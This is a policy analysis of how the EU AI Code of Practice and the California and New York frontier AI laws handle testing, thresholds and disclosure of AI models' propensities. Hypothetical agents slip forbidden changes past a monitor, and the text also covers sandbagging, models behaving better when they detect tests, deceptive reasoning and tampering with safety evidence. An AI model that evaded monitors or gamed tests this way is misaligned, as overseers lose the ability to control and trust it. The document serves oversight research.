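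At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model and the context in which customers are expected to use it, including equivalent tools. Misusers' skills matter most for weapons and hacking, while the expected context matters more for behaviour that appears unprompted. A test in a chat window is poor evidence about an agent that will work for hours with access to a company's servers.

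Some standard elicitation techniques can mislead testers studying dispositions. Appendix 3.2 suggests fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Appendix 3.4 gives test teams access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model that rarely refuses a request. Both help to show what a model can do. But developers use safety training partly to change dispositions, so a helpful-only version may seek power more or less often than the version customers get. The glossary's definition of "model" includes the most advanced versions, with and without mitigations, and the versions in wide use.

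Signatories must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). In a capability test, sandbagging makes the score too low, and testers can look for it by fine-tuning the model on the task to see whether the score jumps. The equivalent problem in a propensity test is that the model notices the test and behaves better than usual. Fine-tuning helps little here because it may change the behaviour that testers want to observe. By 2026, researchers had found that advanced models can often tell a test from real use and sometimes behave differently as a result.

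To help deal with this, testers can build tests from records of real work, or compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. They can also examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Appendix 3.4 lists activations and written reasoning among the things a test team may need to see.

### How many runs are enough

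Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible in the test setting, and a developer can show it in part by using a large enough sample. The Code sets no minimum sample size, so the developer has to work out how strong the evidence is when a test finds no problem.

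If a developer runs its agent n times independently and sees no bad behaviour, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of such behaviour is about 3/n. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. The table applies this to an agent that customers use a million times a day.

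| Runs with no bad behaviour | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But 300 runs without misbehavior aren't enough to distinguish a harmless agent from one that misbehaves thousands of times a day.

These bounds also assume a well-designed test. If the 30,000 runs consist of 300 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, they provide little more evidence than 300 independent runs, and the bound goes back up to about 1%. If the program or person checking the runs misses half of the bad cases, the bound doubles. If the agent recognises four-fifths of the runs as tests and behaves well in those, only 6,000 runs count, and the bound rises from 100 cases a day to 500.

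A signatory that relied on the 30,000 runs would therefore need to document much more than the total. The glossary's examples of how to show each kind of rigour suggest the following:

- **Internal validity:** the number of runs and of distinct tasks, the lowest rate that the test could reliably detect, the accuracy of the checking, the effect of changing the prompts, and what the developer did to keep test material out of training.
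- **External validity:** a description of the test environment, the ways in which it differs from real work, and the variety of tasks in it. This is the evidence that a rate measured in the test also applies outside it.
- **Reproducibility:** the code, data and settings that other researchers or the AI Office would need to repeat the test.

The glossary lists these as ways of showing rigour, so omitting one isn't automatically a breach. But a signatory that reported "no instances observed" without the number of runs could hardly claim internal validity.

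*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every score carry a bootstrap confidence interval, which testers calculate by repeatedly drawing new samples from their own results and measuring how much the score varies. This is sensible for most scores, but if all 300 results are clean, every new sample is clean too, and a simple bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The 3/n bound gives an upper limit of 1% instead.

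### How much testing a regulator can demand

Larger samples make a test more burdensome, and EU law limits the burden that a regulator can impose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines this limit in *Science*. It was written by AI Office staff and outside researchers in a personal capacity. According to the paper, a required evaluation must be suitable (it provides enough information about the risk), necessary (no less burdensome test is equally informative) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). The paper lists sample size among the factors that determine both a test's burden and its effectiveness.

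They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Their example is a model's ability to find unknown security holes in open-source software. In the cheapest of the three tests they consider, the testers point the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that clearly fails even then is unlikely to succeed against a real target, so the regulator may not need to require a harder test.

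This approach suits propensities less well. Failing an easy hacking test is good evidence that a model would fail a hard one, but behaving well in a short, simple task is poor evidence that it would behave well in a long, frustrating one, because the short task may lack the conditions that bring out bad behaviour. A short, simple test can reveal a bad disposition but can rarely rule one out.

Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. If each run takes an hour, a developer could finish 30,000 runs in that time with about 45 copies of the agent running continuously. Three million runs would take about 4,500 copies. A regulator could reasonably require the smaller test, but the larger one might be disproportionate for a single behaviour. However, Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle gives considerable weight to testing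 until evaluators have adequate confidence in their estimate of the risk.

### Independent external evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, which must give them adequate access, information and time. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. This restriction is particularly useful for propensities because a developer that learned the evaluators' scenarios could train its model, even unintentionally, to behave well in exactly those situations.

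The appendix has two exceptions to its requirement for external evaluators. A signatory that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A signatory also doesn't need external evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that already meets the Code's conditions.

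The test for "similarly safe or safer" works better for capabilities than for propensities. The new model's scores on simple benchmarks must all be lower than, equal to or only negligibly higher than the reference model's. This makes sense for a hacking benchmark but not for an honesty benchmark, where a lower score suggests more danger. There must also be no "known differences" in propensities or other characteristics that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. A developer that hadn't measured the new model's propensities could meet this condition because it would know of no differences. The Code limits this loophole by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty and by ruling out the exception if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

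### What public benchmarks cover

Signatories might hope to do much of this testing with public benchmarks, which are cheap to run and easy to compare. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities six well-known benchmarks cover. It drew five from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. It left out benchmarks that test only coding or mathematics. The six contain 194,955 questions, including 115,700 from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 58,492 from BBQ, a test of social bias.

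The researchers had a language model label every question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. To choose the model, they compared three models' labels with experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

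The labelling prompt listed 13 capabilities and nine propensities, whereas the final Code lists 14 and ten. The prompt combined misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values into one item, and it omitted capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights. These are the label counts for propensities, and one question can have several labels.

| Propensity | Questions |
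|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 |
| Goal-pursuing, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking | 15 |
| Collusion with other AI models | 0 |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models | 0 |

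A more detailed breakdown by benchmark gives slightly different totals, such as 106,680 for hallucination, but shows the same pattern. Counts for capabilities are much lower. The largest is 9,502, for processing several kinds of media, and Prandi and colleagues consider even that misleading because most of those questions only describe images in words. Offensive cyber skills had 31 questions, self-reasoning 11 and autonomy five. Evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research had none.

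The researchers conclude that benchmarks concentrate on a few propensities and neglect capabilities. That is true of the labels, but many of the questions in the table barely test a disposition. Of the hallucination labels, 88,648 come from MMLU, where the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. A wrong answer may show only that the model doesn't know the subject. Most of the misalignment questions test knowledge of ethical theories, and a model could answer all of them correctly and still delete the tests that its code fails.

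The gap is widest for loss of control. The Code does not map capabilities and propensities to this risk, so Prandi and colleagues chose the ones they thought contributed to it. They found 844 relevant questions, 0.4% of the total, and all but 31 were the misalignment questions.

The labelling is least certain for rare behaviours. The whole collection has only 15 questions on power-seeking, so the experts' sample of 597 probably contained none, and the kappa scores don't show whether Gemini could recognise one. The researchers argue that the zero counts for capabilities would hold even with a significant margin of error, which is plausible for collections made up mostly of exam-style questions. They also acknowledge that their study leaves out the specialised and often confidential evaluations that outside organisations, such as METR and Apollo, carry out for developers. The study therefore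 can't establish that developers fail to test for power-seeking or collusion, but a signatory relying on these six benchmarks would have almost no evidence about either.

### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model from the day they place it on the market until they retire it. They must gather information about its "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so the doubt about "and/or" arises here too. If they build their own products on the model, they must monitor it in those products. They must take into account a list of example methods, such as user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving logs and support for outside research, but they don't have to adopt any particular one.

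Monitoring can solve some of the problems of testing. If the software agent's developer checked a random 30,000 of a day's million runs and found nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound would again be about 0.01%. These runs would be real work for customers, so there would be no artificial test for the agent to recognise. Ten clean days would lower the bound to about 0.001%, if the agent and its work stayed the same and the checks caught every bad case. But any harm found this way has already happened.

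One listed method is to monitor what outsiders can't see, such as the chains of thought that some developers hide from users. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and it can expose a disposition that has no visible effect. For example, if an agent considers switching off logging but finds that it lacks permission, its final output may look normal even though its chain of thought contains the plan.

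A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The Code gives "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" as an example of an undesirable propensity that developers might reduce by filtering the training data. A developer that found no sign of bad intentions in its model's reasoning would still need to check what the model did.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought (where these exist), and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too. By comparing the two versions, evaluators could see how much of a model's good behaviour comes from its safety training.

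Monitoring under Measure 3.5 has two large gaps. It starts only when a model goes on the market, so before then only the lighter-touch evaluations cover a model in internal use. And if a developer publishes a model for download, the developer can't see what the model does on other people's computers and has to rely on public reports and outside research.

### No prescribed tests in California or New York

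Neither state law has an equivalent of Appendix 3. Large developers choose which tests to include in their frontier AI frameworks. The text published by the New York State Legislature requires the framework to describe in detail how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It doesn't set a sample size, a standard of elicitation or a list of behaviours to test. A developer therefore has to test a disposition only if it has committed to do so in its own framework.

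Some of the other topics the framework must cover could lead a developer to test dispositions. One is the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight. The developer could assess this by measuring how often the model tries. It could instead measure only whether the model succeeds when told to, or explain that the model's permissions are too narrow for an evasion to do much damage. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, and how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry consensus best practices". If propensity tests became an accepted part of those standards, a framework that ignored such tests would be harder to defend.

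New York's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework, so a developer can take on a legal duty to test dispositions by including that testing in its framework.

Suppose one company promises to run 30,000 ordinary tasks before each release and check every one for attempts to avoid monitoring, but releases a model after running 10,000 to meet a launch date. A competitor promises only to test whether its model can avoid monitoring when told to, and does so. The first company has broken the law and the second has complied, even though the first knows far more about its model's dispositions.

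The state laws therefore give developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks. Developers can also weaken a promise later, although they must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so neither state requires them to say how they test.

The Code could lead companies to promise more under state law. A signatory has to write a Safety and Security Framework for the EU, with at least a high-level description of how it assesses systemic risks, and it might publish one document that also serves as the frontier AI framework that state law requires. If that document committed the company to testing its models' propensities for catastrophic risk, New York could enforce the commitment, even though the company first made it under a voluntary European code.

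## How dispositions enter risk thresholds and release decisions

Under the Code, signatories use their test results to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires them to set the criteria in advance, and Measure 4.2 bars them from going ahead with a model that fails those criteria. California and New York require large developers to describe thresholds, but neither state requires them to hold back a model that crosses one.

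### Tiers defined by capability

For each systemic risk, a signatory to the Code of Practice must normally define systemic risk tiers against which it judges the model. The Code requires these tiers to be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they "may additionally incorporate model propensities", risk estimates or other suitable metrics. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

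A signatory can therefore define a tier by capability alone, or by capability and propensity together, but not by propensity alone. If tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory may use other criteria. For example, a developer that considered sycophancy a systemic risk could instead limit how often its model encourages a user's delusion. This exception doesn't cover the four specified risks, so signatories must define capability tiers for loss of control even if that risk depends heavily on dispositions.

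Building tiers on capabilities has two advantages. A developer can often predict roughly what its next model will be able to do and prepare safeguards in time, but it has much less basis for predicting how often the model will misbehave. Safeguards designed for the worst a model could do also still work if the model behaves worse in use than in tests. However, a successor that has the same abilities but behaves worse stays in the same tier and triggers no new safeguards.

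METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for developers that want to comply with the Code. The August 2025 version bases its tiers on capabilities. For example, a model reaches the sample tier for cyber offence if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Developers consider propensities earlier, when they choose which risks to analyse beyond the mandatory four. METR warned that the template might not fully adhere to the Code and wasn't its idea of an ideal framework, so it shows a likely way of complying more than a recommended one.

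### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a developer retrains the software agent from the earlier example so that it attempts forbidden changes a tenth as often. Agent A is the retrained version and Agent B is the original. The customer-facing figures below are based on an assumed million runs a day. The last row is also based on an assumed one-in-a-million chance that any given undetected forbidden change causes a disaster.

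| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a forbidden change past the monitor when told to | 80% | 80% |
| Does so unasked in ordinary work | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Undetected forbidden changes a day | 500 | 5,000 |
| Chance of at least one disaster in a year | 17% | 84% |

A tier based only on capability cannot separate the two agents. If the developer's tier for loss of control starts at 50% on the instructed test, both agents have reached it and need the same safeguards, and if it starts at 90%, neither has reached it.

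The developer could add a propensity to the tier, for example by requiring extra safeguards when the unasked rate exceeds 0.1%. For the tier to be "measurable", the developer would need enough runs to tell whether an agent's rate is above or below 0.1%. In 12,000 runs, Agent A would produce about six cases, just few enough to put the 95% upper bound on its rate below 0.1%. Agent B would produce about 60. The developer would also have to fix the mix of tasks in advance, because an easier mix would lower both rates.

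A developer that keeps a capability-only tier still has to estimate the probability of harm under Measure 3.4, and the estimates for the two agents differ widely, at 17% and 84%. But the Code accepts qualitative estimates, which can hide a tenfold difference. If only one undetected change in 100 million caused a disaster, the agents' yearly chances of causing one would be about 0.2% and 1.8%, and a risk matrix that labeled everything under 5% "unlikely" would put both in the same cell.

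Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Its examples include safeguards being circumvented or subverted, which is what the agents do to the monitor. If the developer accepts at most 1,000 undetected changes a day, Agent A seems to pass with 500. But harder work can raise the rate. In the earlier example, a customer with many nearly impossible tasks saw about three times the average rate. If that mix of tasks became typical, Agent A would make about 1,600 undetected changes a day. A developer that applied the margin properly might reject both agents, or accept Agent A only for easier work.

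When a signatory decides whether the systemic risks are acceptable, it must consider at least what it learned from identifying and analysing them, and it must assess the overall risk as well as each risk separately. A signatory that knew about Agent B's 5,000 changes couldn't leave them out on the grounds that its tiers measure something else. It must also justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable. A developer with capability-only tiers would have to show how rarely its agent attempts a forbidden change, unless its safeguards would hold even if the agent attempted one in every run.

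### The bar on proceeding

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model, including using it internally, only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If Agent B does not meet this standard, the developer must first take appropriate measures, which might include keeping the agent off the market, restricting who can use it, or recalling it. The developer must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment. Retraining Agent B into Agent A or requiring a person to approve each change would count as a safeguard. The same duty applies if the developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

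Each signatory writes its own criteria, and these determine how strict the bar is. The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster or rate of misbehaviour. A developer that chose a limit of 10,000 undetected changes a day could pass both agents, although it would have to justify that limit to the AI Office.

### Similarly safe or safer models

Signatories may do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model, so they don't have to repeat work on minor variants. The reference model must have either gone through the Code's full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The signatory must also have enough information about its characteristics, including its propensities, and no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

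The new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks, have no known difference that could materially raise the risk and, as far as the signatory can reasonably foresee, create no materially different way for the risk to materialise. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies for the exemption from external evaluation on every identified risk, the signatory also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. The signatory must still run its own evaluations and decide whether the risks are acceptable.

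The word "known" in the exemption may favour developers who test less. Suppose Agent A is the reference model and Agent B is its successor. Their benchmark scores are equal, but Agent B behaves badly ten times as often, so the exemption depends on whether the developer knows about that difference. In 300 ordinary runs, Agent B has a 22% chance of showing no bad cases and a 56% chance of showing at most one, and a single case could easily be bad luck. In 3,000 runs, it would show about 15, against one or two for Agent A. A developer that ran the longer test would probably lose the exemption, and one that stopped at 300 runs would probably keep it.

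The exemption's required safety margin works against this, because 300 runs cannot rule out a rate of up to about 1%, twice Agent B's. The developer must also run its own full evaluations of Agent B before release, and it should find the difference if these must cover propensities for loss of control. But if "and/or" in Measure 3.2 is read permissively, the developer could test only capabilities and never find the difference.

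The definition of a reference model makes the problem worse, because the Code assumes that a signatory has sufficient visibility into any model it developed itself. A company could use a model from 2024 as its reference without having measured how often that model misbehaves. Appendix 2 also doesn't stop a company from using each new model that has been through the full process as the reference for the next. If the rate of misbehaviour doubled with each of four releases, it would end up 16 times as high, even though a few thousand runs might not reveal any single doubling.

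On balance, the word "known" gives developers some reason not to look for differences. The benefit to them is modest because Measure 4.2 still applies to them, but the exemption removes the outside evaluators, who would be most likely to notice a difference. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### Thresholds in California and New York

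The state laws also link thresholds to capabilities. Unlike the Code, they don't provide for adding propensities, although developers may add behavioural thresholds of their own. SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer applies safeguards "based on the results" of its capability assessments (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and New York's law has the same requirement.

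Agents A and B would get the same results in these assessments, so a developer could describe the same safeguards for both. They could differ under the duty on internal use, because Agent B circumvents the monitor ten times as often. The text of the state laws therefore gives a model's behaviour more weight when the company uses the model internally than when it decides whether to sell it.

Neither law forbids a developer to release a model that crosses its thresholds. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively within the company, but the developer decides whether to go ahead. A company could find that Agent B carries an 84% yearly chance of disaster, release it, and still comply, if its framework allowed the release and it didn't mislead anyone about the risk. Releasing the model would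 break the law if the framework promised not to release such a model.

Both legislatures said in their findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but this expectation imposes no separate duty. New York's one bar on deployment is that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but doesn't have to mention the model's risks.

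Anthropic backed SB 53 but has since argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" because AI is advancing so fast. It wants governments to be able to stop dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

### Misalignment in Anthropic's framework

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on the most severe risks, took effect on 8 July 2026. One of its thresholds, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these features must make it plausible that the system could, if directed to do so, carry out sabotage that makes a later global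 catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.

The threshold combines capabilities with affordances and, despite its name, doesn't require a model to be misaligned, so Agents A and B would cross it together if they had the same job. Propensities matter after a model crosses it. Anthropic undertakes to set out its systems' "capabilities and propensities, our monitoring practices, and the overall level of risk" in Risk Reports, which it publishes with some redactions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary of the February 2026 version by the research organisation GovAI, mentions only capabilities and monitoring at this threshold. Anthropic may have added propensities since then, or the summary may have left them out.

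The policy also recommends that every developer at this threshold make "a strong argument" that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument may rest mostly on the systems' limited capabilities. As that becomes harder, it would probably combine restrictions on the models, internal monitoring, capability tests and "evidence that AI models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

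A further threshold covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. At this threshold, the company plans "systematic alignment assessments" of its Claude models' behavioural patterns and propensities. It also warns that by then AI systems might have produced much of the evidence about their own safety, and could have tampered with it.

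Anthropic previously relied more on capability as a proxy, requiring a written case about misalignment only after a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5. A company can write such a report without first deciding whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

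Version 3 of the policy is looser than the Code on release decisions. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company now says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, and it considers in its Risk Reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. But Anthropic has also signed the Code, and Measures 4.1 and 4.2 make no exception for what competitors do and don't mention benefits. Anthropic would still have to find Agent B's risks acceptable before selling it in the EU.

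Anthropic sets out how it complies with SB 53 and other rules in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control" through a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities". On that description, the document that California can enforce is based on capability tiers, while Anthropic's commitment to report on propensities is in its voluntary policy. Anthropic could change the voluntary policy without triggering SB 53's duty to publish and justify changes to a framework.

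### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also start from capabilities. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) compared the three companies' policies and found that Google DeepMind monitors for "Critical Capability Levels" and OpenAI monitors for High or Critical capabilities in its "Tracked Categories".

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels for misuse, misalignment and resistance to shutdown, according to Future AGI (2026), a software vendor. Because they are capability levels, the last two presumably measure whether a model could undermine human control if it were misaligned, not whether it tends to. Reaching an alert threshold leads to a review. According to the wording quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), company bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council then approve the response plan.

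Version 3.0 of the framework appeared before 17 April 2026, the date Future AGI gives for it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 3.0 alongside version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February. The April date may belong to a later revision.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to treating dispositions as an open research question. It names sandbagging and undermining safeguards, both model behaviors, but places them in research categories that OpenAI is still studying, outside the Tracked Categories. Future AGI reports that OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and during development once a model is at Critical. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. Like Measure 4.2, this requirement can delay a release, but it depends on a model's score in a tracked capability.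 Agents A and B would be at the same OpenAI level if they had the same score in that capability.

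## What developers must publish or file about dispositions

Disclosure rules determine whether anyone outside the company learns that Agent B makes ten times as many undetected forbidden changes as Agent A. Signatories to the Code give the AI Office most of their evidence about a model's dispositions but have to publish little of it. In California, large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and privately file only summaries about models in internal use and any incident reports. New York will follow the Californian pattern from 1 January 2027.

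### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market. Samwald and colleagues set out the contents in Measures 7.1 to 7.5, and these parts concern dispositions:

- a high-level description of the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, and of how the model differs from the signatory's other models on the market (7.1)
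- a specification of how the signatory intends the model to behave, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt, which is the standing text it receives before a user's first message (7.1)
- a detailed justification for accepting the model's systemic risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold (7.2)
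- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, an account of how testers ran, scored and elicited each evaluation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each (7.3)
- the limitations of the safety mitigations (7.3)
- a high-level description of how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities (7.3)
- any available reports from the independent external evaluators (7.4)
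- information on material changes to the wider risk landscape, for example if people find the model's chain of thought harder to read (7.5)

Officials can compare the test results with the specification. If the specification prohibits the software agent from changing files that the monitor protects, the 0.5% of ordinary runs in which the agent changes them are evidence of misalignment with human intent. Without a specification, the developer could more easily argue that the agent had interpreted its task reasonably.

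The description of propensities could be as short as one sentence saying that the agent rarely evades monitoring. Most of the useful evidence will come from the evaluation results. A signatory that tested only capabilities would still have to describe the model's propensities under Measure 7.1, and the AI Office could reasonably ask what the description was based on.

Five random samples are too few to show rare behaviour. If 0.5% of runs contain a forbidden change, the chance that at least one of five does is about 2.5% (1 − 0.995^5). The samples still help readers check whether the tasks resemble real work and whether the scoring makes sense. The Code also requires signatories to include any runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and to supply a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks.

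Signatories must also explain the limitations of their safeguards. One limitation the Code mentions is that training on examples of undesirable behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. Some of the fall in the measured rate after Agent B was retrained into Agent A could have come from the agent learning to make forbidden changes that testers overlook. A developer that relied on the 0.05% figure would have to discuss this possibility.

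The forecast of future propensities will probably be the weakest part of most reports. Developers can extrapolate benchmark scores but have no comparable method for predicting how often a model will misbehave after its next round of training. According to a recital, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change.

### Timing, updates and records

Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to include only the justification for accepting the risks and the information on the wider risk landscape. Officials might therefore wait three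 weeks after release for the description of the model's propensities and the evaluation results.

Signatories must update the report on the same grounds that require a new full risk assessment. The Code's examples include near misses, changes in how customers use the model, evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, and a material change in the model's propensities, for instance through further training or access to more tools. These cover most of the ways a published rate can become wrong. For example, if customers gave Agent A much harder work, its rate would rise even though the model had not changed, and the change in use could require an update.

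If a signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and update its report before releasing the changed version. If something else prompts the update, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The signatory must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models applies. Each update includes a changelog that explains what the signatory changed and why.

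The AI Office can also request documents that aren't in the Model Report. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment. For example, an official could ask for the record of why a company stopped an evaluation after 300 runs.

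### What signatories must publish

The public part is much narrower. Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to mention propensities. The signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make its safeguards less effective.

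A compliant summary for Agent B might state that the developer assessed loss of control, found the risk acceptable and set up a monitor for the agent. A customer reading it wouldn't learn that the agent gets a forbidden change past the monitor in one of every 200 ordinary runs.

A signatory could argue that publication isn't "necessary" because the AI Office already has the evidence and can act on it, or because the signatory can warn its customers privately. The case for publishing is stronger for dispositions than for weapons knowledge, because customers control many of the affordances. A company that knew its agent misbehaved in 3% of runs on nearly impossible tasks could require a person to approve changes during those tasks. Researchers could also look for the same behaviour in other models. Publishing details of what a model knows about pathogens might help attackers more than anyone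 else. The signatory is the first to judge whether publication is necessary, and the Code's only guidance is the word "necessary" and the recital on interpreting the text in light of its purpose.

### Transparency reports in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to post a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The required contents are the same under both laws.

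| Contents | Who must publish it | Could it reveal a disposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website, a way to contact it, release date, languages, types of output | Every frontier developer | No |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | Only indirectly, if a known tendency led to a restriction |
| Summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's framework | Large frontier developers | Yes, if those assessments cover behaviour |
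| Summary of the results | Large frontier developers | Yes, on the same condition |
| Summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved | Large frontier developers | It could show whether outsiders tested behaviour |
| Summary of other steps taken to fulfil the framework | Large frontier developers | Yes, for example a review of the model's behaviour before release |

A smaller frontier developer can comply without publishing anything about how its model behaves. What a large developer must publish depends on its own framework. If the company has promised to measure how often its agent tries to evade monitoring, it must summarise the measurement and the result. If it has promised only to test whether the agent can evade monitoring when told to, the 0.5% rate isn't part of a required assessment, so the company can leave it out unless doing so makes what it does publish misleading.

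Even if a developer promises to measure a disposition, the measurement counts only as part of a catastrophic risk assessment, and the laws don't specify how detailed a summary must be. California encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. New York's law doesn't include this encouragement.

Also, fewer events trigger the duty to publish than the duty to update a Model Report. Purely internal use of a model doesn't count as deployment, and neither does giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. A release requires a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" the model, and its framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The transparency provisions don't clearly require a new report if the developer discovers six months after release that its agent misbehaves ten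 times as often as the tests suggested, or if it gives the agent wider permissions. Either event could require a signatory to update its Model Report.

### "Approaches" and "handles"

Large developers must also publish their frontier AI framework. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same ten topics for it in almost the same words, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one.

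A developer could describe its approach to oversight evasion in one sentence, saying that it tests its models before internal use and monitors them afterwards. That sentence would be much harder to defend as a detailed account of how the developer handles the risk. A reader in New York could reasonably expect to learn what the tests are, who reviews the results and what happens when a model fails. "Handles" also suggests current practice, whereas "approaches" could cover a general philosophy or an intention.

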